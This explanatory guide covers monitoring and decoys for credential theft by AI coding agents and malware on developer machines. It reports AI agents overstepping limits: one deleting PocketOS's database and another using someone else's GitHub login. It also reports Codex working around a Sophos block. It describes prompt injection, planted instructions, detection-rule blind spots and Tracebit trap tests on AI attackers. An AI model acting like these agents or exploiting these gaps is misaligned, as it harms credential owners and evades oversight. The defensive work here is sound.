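Claude Code can send a record of its activity to a company's logging system. Niemi, from the internal security team at the monitoring software company Elastic, lists five kinds of event in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*: model requests, model errors, user prompts, tool results, and decisions on whether a tool may run. The decision events show whether a setting, a hook or the user approved the action. An investigator can put a session's events in order to see what the developer asked for before the agent opened a key file.

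This log is off by default. Even when it is on, it omits prompts and the details of tool calls unless someone enables them. Without those details, an investigator can see that the agent ran a shell command but not which one.

Administrators can set the log's destination so that developers can't redirect it. But according to Anthropic, a project's settings file can switch off part of the log unless the company's settings, or those the developer starts Claude Code with, also set the exporter. A hostile repository could use this to hide what the agent does there, so the company should set the exporter as well as the destination.

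An individual developer can get a simpler log from Prempti, an experimental tool that the Falco project introduced on 12 May 2026, according to Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* (CNCF, 2026). It checks each Claude Code tool call against rules before the call runs. The default rules cover `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws`, `.env` files and reads outside the project folder. Grasso recommends starting in "monitor" mode, which logs matches without blocking anything, and using a few sessions to adjust the rules.

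Prempti records what the agent asks to do. Grasso explains that if the agent compiles a program and runs it, the log contains those two commands but not the files the program opens. Niemi addresses this by matching the agent's log with the operating system's log by computer and time. The operating system's log shows what a command did, and the agent's log helps explain why it ran.

### Elastic's rule for AI tools

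Elastic publishes many of its detection rules, so outsiders can check what the rules would catch. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) raises an alert when an AI tool opens, creates or changes a file whose name is on a list. The September 2026 version names the processes of 19 tools, including Claude, Cursor, Codex, Copilot and several programs for running models locally.

The file list in Elastic's rule has seven shell startup files and 19 names associated with credentials. Eight of the 19 belong to browsers. Others include the Mac's login keychain, the AWS `credentials` file and the Google Cloud tool's `credentials.db`. Elastic rates the alert high severity, with a risk score of 73 out of 100. The rule runs every five minutes and checks the previous nine minutes.

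Elastic says false positives can come from AI-based security scanners and from developers who use AI tools to analyse code. It rates the rule's noise "medium" but gives no figure. The rule's history shows the problem more clearly. On Windows, Chrome uses a file called `Local State` to protect passwords, and many other desktop apps have a file with the same name. In January 2026, Elastic exempted only the Claude app's own copy. The September version exempts files with that name in the usual app folders, whichever AI tool opens them.

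The accompanying instructions tell the investigator to:

- check which AI tool caused the alert, and whether the company allows it;
- ask whether this is normal for that user;
- see which files the tool opened, and whether it went through several sensitive folders in a row;
- look for other alerts at about the same time, especially for data leaving the machine;
- check whether the tool had just opened or created agent configuration files, which may contain planted instructions;
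- find out whether an MCP server or an automated job ran first.

These are good questions, but the rule would miss many of the reads that should prompt them. Its description mentions SSH private keys, but the only SSH file in its query is `known_hosts`, which identifies servers and contains no private key. The query also leaves out `.env`, `.npmrc`, GitHub's `hosts.yml` and the MCP configuration files. Of the nine credentials on the example laptop, it clearly covers only the old AWS key. It may also cover the keychain entry if the agent opens the keychain file directly.

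On Linux, the rule receives events only when a program creates a file, so an agent can read every existing key without an alert. Identifying agents by process name is also a problem. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Gemini's command-line tool runs under Node, which also runs a lot of other software. A rule that looks for a process called `gemini-cli` will probably miss it.

### Why process ancestry matters

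Elastic's rule checks the name of the process that opens the file, but not the programs that started that process. It matches when Claude Code opens `~/.aws/credentials` with its built-in file tool, because the process is called `claude`, but not when Claude Code runs `cat` on the same file, because that process is called `cat`. With an infected package, there are even more processes between `claude` and the one that opens the file. `claude` starts a shell, the shell starts `npm`, `npm` starts an install script, and the script starts a secret scanner.

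Agents often create such chains. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a session in which an agent went through five rounds of tool use in ten seconds, starting a new shell each time. The developer saw a single reply, while the kernel recorded 64 program starts, some of them several levels below the agent in the process tree.

A rule can use process ancestry, the record of which program started which, to find the agent anywhere in the chain. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* describes a field that labels file events with the name of the agent whose session produced them. A rule can then cover any program, including `cat`, that opens an AWS credential file during a Claude Code session.

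Another rule from Elastic (2026), *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*, also uses ancestry. It groups alerts from Elastic's endpoint product by the agent they descend from, and raises a critical alert if a group contains at least two kinds. Requiring two kinds should filter out many harmless events, but a single quiet read of a key wouldn't trigger the critical alert. The query also refers to a separate rule for credential access by an agent's descendants, which should cover the `cat` example.

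In July 2026, Elastic had a stream of noisy alerts from a developer's Mac, mostly about tunnelling and VPN programs, with some related to AI tools. Investigators used process ancestry to trace the activity back to the coding agent and connect the alerts into one sequence, which included sending out credentials and installing a LaunchAgent, a program that macOS starts at login.

The same case shows a limit of tracing process ancestry. When macOS starts a LaunchAgent at the next login, the LaunchAgent's parent is the system's launcher, so the coding agent no longer appears in the chain of parent processes. Containers have a similar effect because Docker's background service starts them on the agent's behalf.

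A rule can connect events by user and time as well as by ancestry. Elastic's *Multi-Cloud CLI Token and Credential Access Commands* flags a user who runs commands aimed at two or more of seven services, such as AWS, GitHub and Kubernetes, within about five minutes. It checks the text of commands, so it misses a script that opens the credential files itself. It also matches `aws sts get-caller-identity` and `gh auth status`, which developers use to check who they are logged in as. An agent that runs both before a deployment would set off a high-severity alert without printing a secret.

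### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a company has 500 developer machines. Ordinary tools read credential files ten times a day on each machine, and one real theft occurs each month across the company. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, not measured.

An alert on every read would produce 500 × 10 × 30 = 150,000 false alerts a month for one true case. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 31 full-time employees, so in practice people would stop checking them.

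The other rows assume that expected tools make 99% of the harmless reads. Each theft counts as one alert.

| What triggers an alert | False alerts a month | Thefts caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any read | 150,000 | 100% | 1 in 150,000 |
| A read by an unexpected program | 1,500 | 90% | 1 in 1,670 |
| Unexpected reads of three unrelated stores in one session | 10 | 60% | 1 in 18 |
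| An unexpected read, then traffic to a new address | 30 | 45% | 1 in 68 |
| Either of the last two | Up to 40 | 75% | 1 in 54 |

The 75% detection rate assumes that, among thefts by unexpected programs, the two narrower rules miss thefts independently of each other. Requiring both conditions would catch only 30% of thefts. With one theft a month, it would miss about eight a year, compared with three if either condition were enough. Forty false alerts a month is a little more than one a day, which a small team can investigate properly.

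#### Excluding expected tools

Monitoring works best for files that only one program should open. Splunk's *Windows Credentials from Password Stores Chrome Login Data Access* detects any program other than Chrome that opens Chrome's password file. Sysdig's researchers do the same for AI tools, with an alert when a program outside the agent's own family of processes opens the agent's configuration folder. Unlike Elastic's rule for AI tools, this alert covers malware looking for AI logins.

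Excluding expected tools from alerts misses thefts that go through those tools. The s1ngularity malware got GitHub tokens by running GitHub's command-line tool, which reads its saved login in normal use. Many developer tools run under Python or Node, and excluding those interpreters would hide almost any script they run. An exclusion should therefore identify a program by its full path or code signature, together with the file it normally reads.

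#### Requiring several stores

Few ordinary tasks need to read an SSH key, an npm token and a browser's password file all within a few minutes. The Shai-Hulud worm would stand out because it searches hundreds of locations. Backup programs and the inventory scanner would also stand out, so both need an exception.

An agent that needs only one credential won't trigger this rule. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's database used a single token, and so did the Claude agent that opened a pull request with someone else's GitHub login.

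#### Adding outgoing traffic

Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* flags AI tools on Macs that contact an unusual domain. Another of its rules, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, flags AI tools that encode data or split it into pieces before connecting to the network. Elastic warns that harmless data processing can trigger the second rule.

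A rule that flags connections to new addresses would have missed the s1ngularity uploads, because they went to GitHub, which developers' machines contact every day. It would also miss a thief who waits a day before sending anything, and an agent that uses the credential on the same machine.

### What the measurements show

None of the companies that published these rules reports what share of thefts they catch. Hernández and Lo Prete describe their four rules as high-confidence and tuned on production systems, but this is a vendor's claim without supporting numbers.

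The best measurements of this kind of monitoring concern false alarms. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines. Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocked activity that came from AI agents, counted by the number of machines affected. Sophos doesn't say how many machines it monitored, so we can't tell how often agents set off these alarms.

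Much of the activity that triggered Sophos's rules seems to have been ordinary work. The most common trigger was decrypting browser data. In Sophos's example, a browser automation add-on for Claude Code did this to control a browser session. Sophos calls the activity "almost certainly benign" but still thinks the rule was right to block it. In another session, Claude closed the browser, ran a Python script that opened the browser's password store, and listed the entries in Credential Manager. Sophos describes the listing command as dumping stored credentials, but it prints only their names.

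Persistence after a block is a weaker sign of a human attacker at the keyboard than it used to be, because agents also persist. When Sophos blocked Codex from downloading a Python installer with one Windows tool, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another tool.

### Logs kept by the service

A cloud service's log shows each time someone uses a credential on any computer. An intruder on the developer's laptop can't edit the log unless the stolen credential allows changes to logging. But if the intruder copies a key, the log shows nothing until they use it.

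CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, usually records a request within minutes, along with the access key's ID and the network address the request came from. The owner of the example laptop can search for the old administrator key's ID to see whether anyone has used the key in the past 90 days. By default, CloudTrail omits some activity, including reads of individual files in Amazon's S3 storage. Elastic's *Multiple Cloud Secrets Accessed by Source Address* notes that CloudTrail records reads from AWS Secrets Manager automatically, but customers have to turn on the equivalent logs at Google Cloud and Azure.

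GitHub's audit log for organisations records changes such as making a private repository public, as the s1ngularity attackers did in the second phase. On the enterprise plan, it also records repository clones, but GitHub keeps those entries for only seven days. A company that wants to investigate older thefts has to copy the entries elsewhere before then.

Alerts based on service logs can be false alarms too. Elastic's rule *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* detects a token used from several IP addresses, which can mean that someone has stolen a copy. It can also mean that the developer's connection uses both IPv4 and IPv6, or that they took their laptop home. In a note on a later revision of the rule, Isai writes that it was still producing about 2,000 alerts a day after several rounds of tuning, but doesn't say how many customers that covers. The revision required activity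 in more than one AWS service and excluded ordinary console logins.

If an agent or malware uses a credential from the developer's own machine, the network address doesn't help detect it, and the actions taken with the credential are more informative. For example, the wfx-loot malware created new long-lived AWS keys, which most developers rarely do. An alert on every new key would probably produce a handful of messages a month, even at a company with 500 machines.

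Kramer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also let companies retrieve logs of account and usage events, which may show someone using a stolen agent login from another computer.

### Developers' privacy

A file-access log limited to credential files reveals little about a person, but the agent's log can reveal much more. Every event that Niemi describes includes the user's email address, and if prompt logging is turned on, an employer can read what a developer asked throughout the day, in order. Niemi also suggests using the cost data to find people with unusually high consumption, which may help with budgeting but is unrelated to protecting keys. Developers who think their employer is evaluating their prompts may switch to a tool the company doesn't monitor.

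Detailed logs can also capture secrets. Another Claude Code option logs the output of file reads and shell commands, up to 60 KB each by default. If the agent opens a `.env` file with this option on, the passwords in it go into the company's logging system, where more people may be able to read them. Logged tool details can also expose a password typed into a command.

To detect credential theft, a company can usually start by logging the file path, the program that accessed it, that program's parent processes, the user and the time. It can leave prompts and file contents out of the central log and ask the developer for the local transcript if an alert needs explaining. Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code are close to this. Its desktop agent, Cowork, includes prompts and tool details as soon as an administrator sets up the export, so setting it up deserves more thought.

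Developers should know what the company records, who can read it and when it is deleted. In many countries the law requires employers to tell staff about monitoring, and sometimes to consult them first. Telling developers also makes alerts easier to resolve, because the quickest way to resolve most of them is to ask the developer what they were doing, and people answer more freely if they already knew about the log.

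## Planting decoy files and credentials, and acting on an alert

Most alerts on real credential files are false alarms. No task needs a decoy, so an alert from one deserves more attention. Decoys are also simple to set up. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rates decoy records, files and credentials as low in complexity. The agency recommended them to small and medium-sized organisations in September 2026.

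A decoy doesn't prevent theft, and it can reveal a theft only if the thief opens or uses it. AI agents sometimes cause false alarms by opening or using decoys themselves.

### From bait files to honeytokens

Cliff Stoll pioneered bait files at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, where German hackers had broken in to look for defence information to sell to the KGB. He needed to keep them connected long enough to trace the line, so he wrote files they would want to read, as Yuill, Zappe and colleagues recount in *Honeyfiles* (2004).

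Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" later, in 2003, in a mailing-list discussion about detecting intruders. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) forwarded the discussion that February to a list about honeypots, which are decoy computers that exist to be attacked. His article on honeytokens, which Symantec (2003) published, defines one as any digital item whose value lies in its unauthorised use. This definition covers documents and database records as well as credentials, although the word now often means a decoy credential.

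Spitzner's best-known example is a hospital record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. Spitzner also suggested putting a different false login in each manager's mailbox. If someone used one of these logins, the company would know whose mail the person had been reading.

Yuill and colleagues built an alarm for ordinary users of a shared file server. A user could mark any of their files as a honeyfile. When someone opened it, the server emailed the user the file's name and the network address of the computer that opened it. The alarm ran on the server because an intruder who controlled a workstation could find or disable an alarm there. Developers today face that problem because their credentials are mostly on their laptop's own disk.

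The researchers tested the system on three students skilled in computer security, and each set off at least one honeyfile. None of them found the files very interesting or searched them carefully, which suggested to the researchers that honeyfiles work better near the top of the folder tree, where a search begins. Three students are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Alerts on opening and alerts on use

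A honeyfile raises an alert when a program opens it. On a laptop, this means setting the operating system to record access to a file that nobody needs. WithSecure Labs' *Using Windows File Auditing to Detect Honeyfile Access* (2017) describes a Windows version that also reports changes and deletions. A decoy credential raises an alert only when someone tries to log in with it, but it does so wherever they try it.

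| What happens | Honeyfile on the laptop | Decoy credential in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| An agent searches the folder for a word | Alert | No alert |
| Malware copies the file and sends it away | Alert, unless the malware disables it | No alert yet |
| A thief tests the credential from another computer | No new alert | Alert |
| A thief keeps the copy and never tests it | Alert when the malware copied it | No alert |
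| An agent tries the credential to finish a task | Alert | Alert |

Some decoy documents contact a web address when a word processor or PDF reader displays them, so malware that only copies the file doesn't set them off.

#### An AWS decoy key, from planting to alert

AWS keys make good decoys because thieves want them and AWS logs most attempts to use them. Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, describe SPACECRAB, a system that produces such keys in bulk. A typical decoy key works as follows:

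1. The defender creates an access key with a policy that denies every action on every resource, and records its owner and location.
2. The defender saves the key on the developer's machine, for example as an extra profile in `~/.aws/credentials`.
3. Someone copies the file. This raises no alert.
4. Someone tries the key. AWS refuses the request and returns an ordinary error.
5. AWS writes the failed request to CloudTrail.
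6. A small program finds the key's ID in the log, adds the recorded owner and location, and sends the alert.

Most of the delay comes from step 5. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) told users of its free decoy keys to expect a wait of up to 20 minutes. The current guide, Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, gives a range of 2 to 30 minutes.

CloudTrail doesn't record every kind of request, so a thief could use a decoy key without appearing in it. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a second check, which uses an AWS report of when each key was last used. AWS produces the report at most once every four hours. The report shows which service the thief contacted, but not the action or the network address. An alert from this check can therefore arrive four hours late and with little detail, but it is much better than no alert.

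### Decoys for developer machines

Canarytokens is the easiest place to start because it needs no account. Zeltser explains in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that the developer chooses a type of decoy, enters an email address for alerts, and saves the decoy wherever it belongs. The service offers dozens of types, including AWS keys, Kubernetes configuration files, documents and internet hostnames. A company can also run the software on its own servers.

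GitGuardian's *Protect endpoints with Honeytokens* describes a paid product for larger groups of machines. Its command adds a decoy AWS profile to a machine or, if the developer uses Kubernetes, a decoy cluster entry in `~/.kube/config`. The command does not change the developer's own entries, and a company can run it repeatedly without creating duplicates. To remove a decoy, an administrator revokes it in GitGuardian, and the next run deletes it from the disk. A dashboard lists the machines that have no decoy.

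Tracebit sells a wider range of decoys. Its *Canary credentials and artifacts that attackers can’t resist* lists SSH keys, browser cookies, package registries and temporary AWS credentials, among others, which companies can send to laptops through their device-management software. Temporary credentials help at a large scale because AWS doesn't store them, so their number is effectively unlimited, while one AWS account can have at most 10,000 active long-term keys, according to Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*. However, temporary credentials expire, so something has to keep replacing them.

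Snare is a free, open-source decoy tool aimed at AI agents. Snare's *Know the moment an agent tries to use bait credentials* describes 18 types of decoy. Snare installs three of them by default, for AWS, SSH and Kubernetes. The AWS decoy uses `credential_process`, a setting that makes AWS tools run a command to get credentials. Snare's command contacts an alert service and then returns fake keys. In the project's example, the alert goes out a hundredth of a second after the AWS tool starts, before the tool has sent anything to AWS.

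That is far faster than CloudTrail, but the alert depends on an AWS tool loading the decoy profile. Malware that takes ordinary keys from the `credentials` file next to it doesn't run the command that sends the alert. A sandbox that blocks connections to unknown sites can also stop the alert when an agent does run the command. A Canarytokens key and a Snare profile therefore complement each other.

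Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* proposes adding a decoy entry called `vault` to an AI tool's MCP configuration file. The entry points to a small program on Cloudflare's servers that imitates an MCP server with two tempting tools, one for reading production secrets and one for querying a production database. The program sends an alert when someone connects, lists the tools or calls one.

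An alert that a program has listed the tools may only mean it was exploring, whereas an alert for a call shows which tool the caller wanted and what they asked it for. Zeltser suggests having the secrets tool return an AWS decoy key, which raises another alert if the caller tries it. He also warns defenders to clean the caller's text before passing it on, because an attacker could use it to plant instructions in the alert.

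| Decoy | What sets it off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canarytokens AWS key | A request to AWS with the key, from any computer | Theft without use |
| GitGuardian AWS profile or Kubernetes entry | Use of the decoy key or token | Theft without use |
| Tracebit temporary AWS credentials | A request to AWS while they are valid | Theft without use, and probably use after expiry |
| Snare AWS profile | An AWS tool that loads the profile and can reach the alert service | Theft of other keys from the same folder |
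| Zeltser's MCP server | A connection to the server | A thief who copies the configuration but never connects |

The owner of the example laptop could start with a free AWS decoy key in `~/.aws/credentials`. It would look plausible there because the old administrator key was in that file, whereas a Kubernetes entry would look out of place on that machine.

### Placing a decoy

A decoy works best where attackers look but the owner doesn't. The worms' search lists are a good guide to where attackers look. For decoys, GitGuardian recommends the files that such malware checks early, including `.env` files, the AWS credential file and the settings of GitHub's command-line tool.

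If a sandbox hides `~/.aws` from the AI agent, a decoy there can't catch the agent, though it can still catch malware that runs outside the sandbox. Catching the agent requires a decoy it can read, such as a spare `.env` file in the project, but the agent is more likely to open that file during normal work.

Tracebit's *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* acknowledges that attackers, including AI models, can recognise some decoys, especially those that are stale or don't match the rest of the machine. A decoy's name shouldn't reveal that it is a trap. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) recommends a name like `AWS_API_CREDS`, with the description stored in the alert system. Yuill and colleagues suggest a name that only the owner would find odd, such as `complete-passwords.txt` for someone who has no partial password files. They also recommend updating the dates on a honeyfile that is supposed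 to be in regular use.

#### One decoy for each machine

If each laptop has its own decoy key, an alert immediately identifies the laptop the key was copied from. If 20 laptops share one key, an alert shows only that someone copied it, and all 20 need investigating. GitGuardian links each decoy to a machine and its owner, and Grafana Labs uses a separate decoy for each location.

The list of decoys should be stored where an intruder on the laptop can't read it. Help Net Security's *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* (2026) reports that CISA similarly tells organisations to keep such records outside their production systems. Developers also shouldn't have their AI agent plant the decoys, because the session transcript would record where they are and an intruder could read it.

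#### Keeping decoys out of real work

An AWS decoy should never be the default profile, and a Kubernetes decoy should never be the current cluster. GitGuardian's command won't make its decoy the current cluster if the file already has one. Scripts that go through every AWS profile need an exception for the decoy, and so do secret scanners that test keys against their provider.

Files that developers share through Git, such as Claude Code's `.mcp.json`, are a poor place for a decoy. A developer who adds Zeltser's entry to that file can disable the entry in their own settings, but a colleague who downloads the project may still connect to it. Grafana Labs also advises using decoys sparingly in public repositories, where automated scanners constantly find and test keys.

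### How many alerts are false

People have long claimed that decoys rarely raise false alarms. A 2003 press article circulated by Information Security News said a well-designed honeytoken should go off only in a malicious attack. GitGuardian now promises "a signal with no ambiguity", and Snare says its three default decoys have near-zero false positives.

Spitzner wrote that an employee who opens a decoy document may just be confused, and that the company will need other evidence to establish intent. Grafana Labs had false alarms of this kind when a handful of staff set off decoys while looking around before the company had announced them. obormot thinks the false-alarm rate is near zero in principle, but makes an exception for shared machines, where another developer may find a planted credential and use it for a real task.

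AI agents weaken the claim further, because they search more widely than people do. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere* (2026) says a company's own approved coding agents "will trip one eventually, and those alerts are noise". Claude Code connects to Zeltser's fake MCP server in every session unless the developer disables the entry. One of Snare's optional decoys contacts Snare's server every time the developer installs a Python package, and reveals the package's name.

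The false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether a decoy sends an alert when it is opened or when it is used. Suppose a company has 500 developers who each run four agent sessions a day for 20 days a month, or 40,000 sessions. If an agent opens a honeyfile in one session out of 200, the company gets 200 false alerts a month. If the agent then tries the credential in one of every 50 of those sessions, a decoy credential produces only four alerts. These rates are invented, but any realistic figures should show the same pattern, because an agent opens many more files than it finds credentials to try.

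Yuill and colleagues said that honeyfiles might not be practical in folders that people search regularly. They added that letting users pause the alarm would create new risks, because users might forget to turn it back on. A coding agent searches a project many times a day, so a honeyfile makes more sense outside the project.

It is also debatable whether an agent's attempt to use a decoy is a false alarm. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had tried a decoy first, the alert would have been a useful warning. *Canary Tokens for the Agentic Era*, by Snare's developers, similarly argues that an agent that looks outside its project may not be malicious, but its owner learns that it can reach more than they thought.

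Tracebit labels alerts to show whether an approved agent caused them, and steers approved agents away from its decoys. This reduces false alarms, but the label identifies only the program. If prompt injection hijacks an approved agent, its alerts get the same label, so a company that ignores alerts with that label could miss an attack.

### What more decoys add

A decoy credential reveals a theft only if the thief tries it, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how many thieves do. If a thief had a 30% chance of trying any given credential, one decoy would reveal 30% of thefts.

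If a thief decides separately whether to test each credential, with a 30% chance each time, the chance of testing none of three decoys is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so three decoys catch about 66% of thefts. But if 30% of thieves test everything they steal and the rest test nothing, three decoys catch the same 30% as one.

Real thieves are probably a mixture. In the middle column, 20% of thieves test every credential and the rest try each one with probability 0.125, so one decoy catches 30% of thieves.

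| Number of decoys | Each credential tried independently | Mixture | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 59% | 30% |

Thieves who use automated tools are more likely to fall in the right-hand column. GitGuardian says that attackers often test stolen credentials automatically, and the first Shai-Hulud worm did this. Against such tools, three decoy AWS keys on one laptop add little over one. Decoys of different types may add more, because a tool that tests only GitHub tokens would never try an AWS key.

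Thieves also have a good reason to test the credentials they steal, because many no longer work. In its *State of Secrets Sprawl* report, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines compromised in a Shai-Hulud attack, and at least 3,760 of them (about 11%) still worked when it first checked.

A honeyfile triggers an alert the first time something reads it, so it doesn't depend on any of this. However, malware with full control of the laptop may stop the alert from getting out. A developer who can tolerate a few false alarms could use one honeyfile in a rarely used folder and one decoy credential.

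### Detections and experiments

The best-documented success with decoy credentials happened on build servers. On 26 April 2025, an attacker exploited a vulnerable GitHub Actions job at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and stole secrets from five public repositories. The company had planted decoy AWS keys among its organisation-level and repository-level secrets. When the attacker tested the stolen secrets with the scanner TruffleHog, it tried a decoy key, and the security team got an alert in Slack.

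According to Grafana Labs, the decoy showed exactly where the attacker had got in, and the team contained the intrusion within minutes. The attacker had deleted the malicious job runs and other traces. The company found no changes to its code and no access to customer data. It believes it would have noticed the intrusion later without the decoys. This is good evidence that decoys can work, but one success doesn't show how often they do, and companies rarely write about decoys that attackers ignored.

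Two experiments with decoys on the open internet show how quickly thieves can act. In *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site*, Nelson put a decoy key in a public `.env` file and got the first alert about two minutes later. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes a small group of decoy servers that gave out 52 or 53 sets of AWS credentials in six days (the article uses both numbers).

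On 29 August, one machine took 17 of those sets. Ten seconds later, it began trying stolen credentials on the cheapest text model in Amazon Bedrock. AWS refused all 19 requests. A similar theft five days later also led to an attempt after ten seconds. Both delays are for credentials that the thief tried, so they don't show what share of the stolen credentials went unused. The attacker's search list included the configuration files of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools, although the bait was on web servers, not real laptops.

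A thief who starts within ten seconds can do a lot before a CloudTrail alert arrives 2 to 30 minutes later. The alert is still useful because stolen tokens often stay valid for days, as the s1ngularity attack showed.

#### Tests against AI attackers

Tracebit has tested its decoys against AI models in AWS accounts built for the purpose. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports 951 attack runs with ten models. The models took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a decoy raised an alert before the first critical action, with a median lead of eight minutes.

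Eight minutes is enough for an automatic response, such as suspending an account, but not for a person who is at lunch, or if the alert takes half an hour to arrive. The test took place in a cloud account full of Tracebit's own decoys. On a laptop, malware can collect every file within seconds and leave, so you can't predict from Brucato's figures how well a single decoy in `~/.aws/credentials` would work.

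Tracebit reports that the models' rate of full compromise fell from 20% to 3% when they were told there might be decoys. This suggests the threat of decoys can deter AI attackers, at least in 2026.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) covers 773 runs with seven models, testing traps meant to waste an attacker's time or steer it away from real targets. Using nine kinds of trap together cut the average number of objectives an attacker completed from 2.48 to 0.23. One trap was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys, and some models treated it as true and stopped.

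The comparison runs contained ordinary decoys, and the attacker still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71. So ordinary decoys can warn a defender, but they do almost nothing to stop the attack. The stronger traps worked better against some models than others. With all nine traps in place, four models reached no objective in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of ten. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. It sells these traps, so independent tests would help. Developers who put such traps on their own laptops might also confuse their own agents.

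On a vulnerable server, the security company Sysdig planted a simpler decoy, a file instructing any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Crystal Morin of Sysdig as saying that every AI-driven attacker the company tracked repeated the marker. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers there were. A human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and moved on.

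### Responding to an alert

CISA advises organisations to tie each decoy to a clear response procedure, and an individual developer should have one too. It can be half a page, with a copy kept somewhere other than the laptop. Grafana Labs recommends setting off a few decoys after planting them, to check that the alerts arrive and that people know what to do.

#### Identify the reader

An alert on a decoy credential normally includes the time, the network address and the name of the program that made the request. The developer can first check whether they or their agent triggered the alert. If the request came from their own network, the agent's transcript for that time may show the command that made it. For a honeyfile, the operating system's log can show which program opened the file.

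If the request came from an unfamiliar address, a copy has probably left the laptop. The address may not lead to the thief, though. In one campaign that hrbrmstr observed, the machines that used the stolen credentials had different addresses from the machines that stole them.

The alert gives the time the decoy was used, but the theft may have happened weeks earlier. A developer can narrow down the date of the theft by replacing the decoy every month and leaving the old ones active at the service. If someone tries the March decoy in June, the theft probably happened in March, or the thief found a backup from that month.

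If a well-meaning agent tried a decoy, the developer only needs to replace any real secret the agent printed and restrict what it can read. If planted text may have steered the agent, the developer also has to find that text, or the attack could recur in the next session. If nobody can explain the alert within a few minutes, it is safer to assume theft and continue investigating later.

#### Stop the malware before revoking keys

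Revoking keys is urgent, but doing it while the infected laptop is running can trigger a wipe, as with the Tensorlake worm. Malware that is still running can also steal the replacement keys.

An individual developer should therefore switch the laptop off first, then revoke the credentials from another computer. Disconnecting the network may not be enough, because malware that can no longer check a token might behave as if someone had revoked it. Switching the laptop off destroys evidence in its memory, so a company with an investigation team may prefer to isolate the laptop and copy its memory first. If a machine has to stay on, the team should remove the malware before revoking any credentials.

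The developer should also rebuild the laptop before putting new keys on it. Deleting the infected package isn't enough, because the malware may have added a program that starts at login or changed the shell's startup files. Opening an infected repository on the clean laptop could also bring the infection back if the repository has start-up hooks like the August worm's. Before opening it, the developer should check its Claude Code and VS Code settings from a computer that won't run them.

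#### Revoke everything the reader could reach

A thief who took a decoy has usually taken other things too. *Canary Tokens for the Agentic Era* points out that a thief who reads a decoy in `~/.aws/credentials` has also read any real keys in the same file. The developer therefore needs to work out what the thief had access to.

| Reader | What to revoke |
|---|---|
| Agent inside a working sandbox | Credentials in the files and environment variables that the sandbox allowed |
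| Agent without a sandbox | Every credential in the developer's files and environment, keychain entries that open without a prompt, and open login sessions |
| Malware running as the developer | The same, plus browser logins; every keychain entry if the developer typed their password into an unexpected window |
| Unknown person with a copy of the decoy | The same as for malware, because something had to copy it |

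On the example laptop, malware could have reached nearly everything in the inventory. The developer would still follow the inventory's order, starting with the AWS administrator key and the production database password if either still works. The developer also needs to revoke the Claude Code login and access to the three MCP services that share its keychain entry. The SSH key with a passphrase is less urgent, but malware could have used it through the SSH agent, so the developer should replace it and check the web server for changes.

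The developer should also check each service for keys, users, apps and permissions they don't recognise, in case the thief left a way back in, as the wfx-loot malware did.

After the rebuild, the laptop needs a new decoy under a different name. Grafana Labs keeps the old one for its investigators, because the attacker might use it again or sell it. If the old key stays active at the service, the next attempt to use it, possibly by a buyer, will raise another alert.
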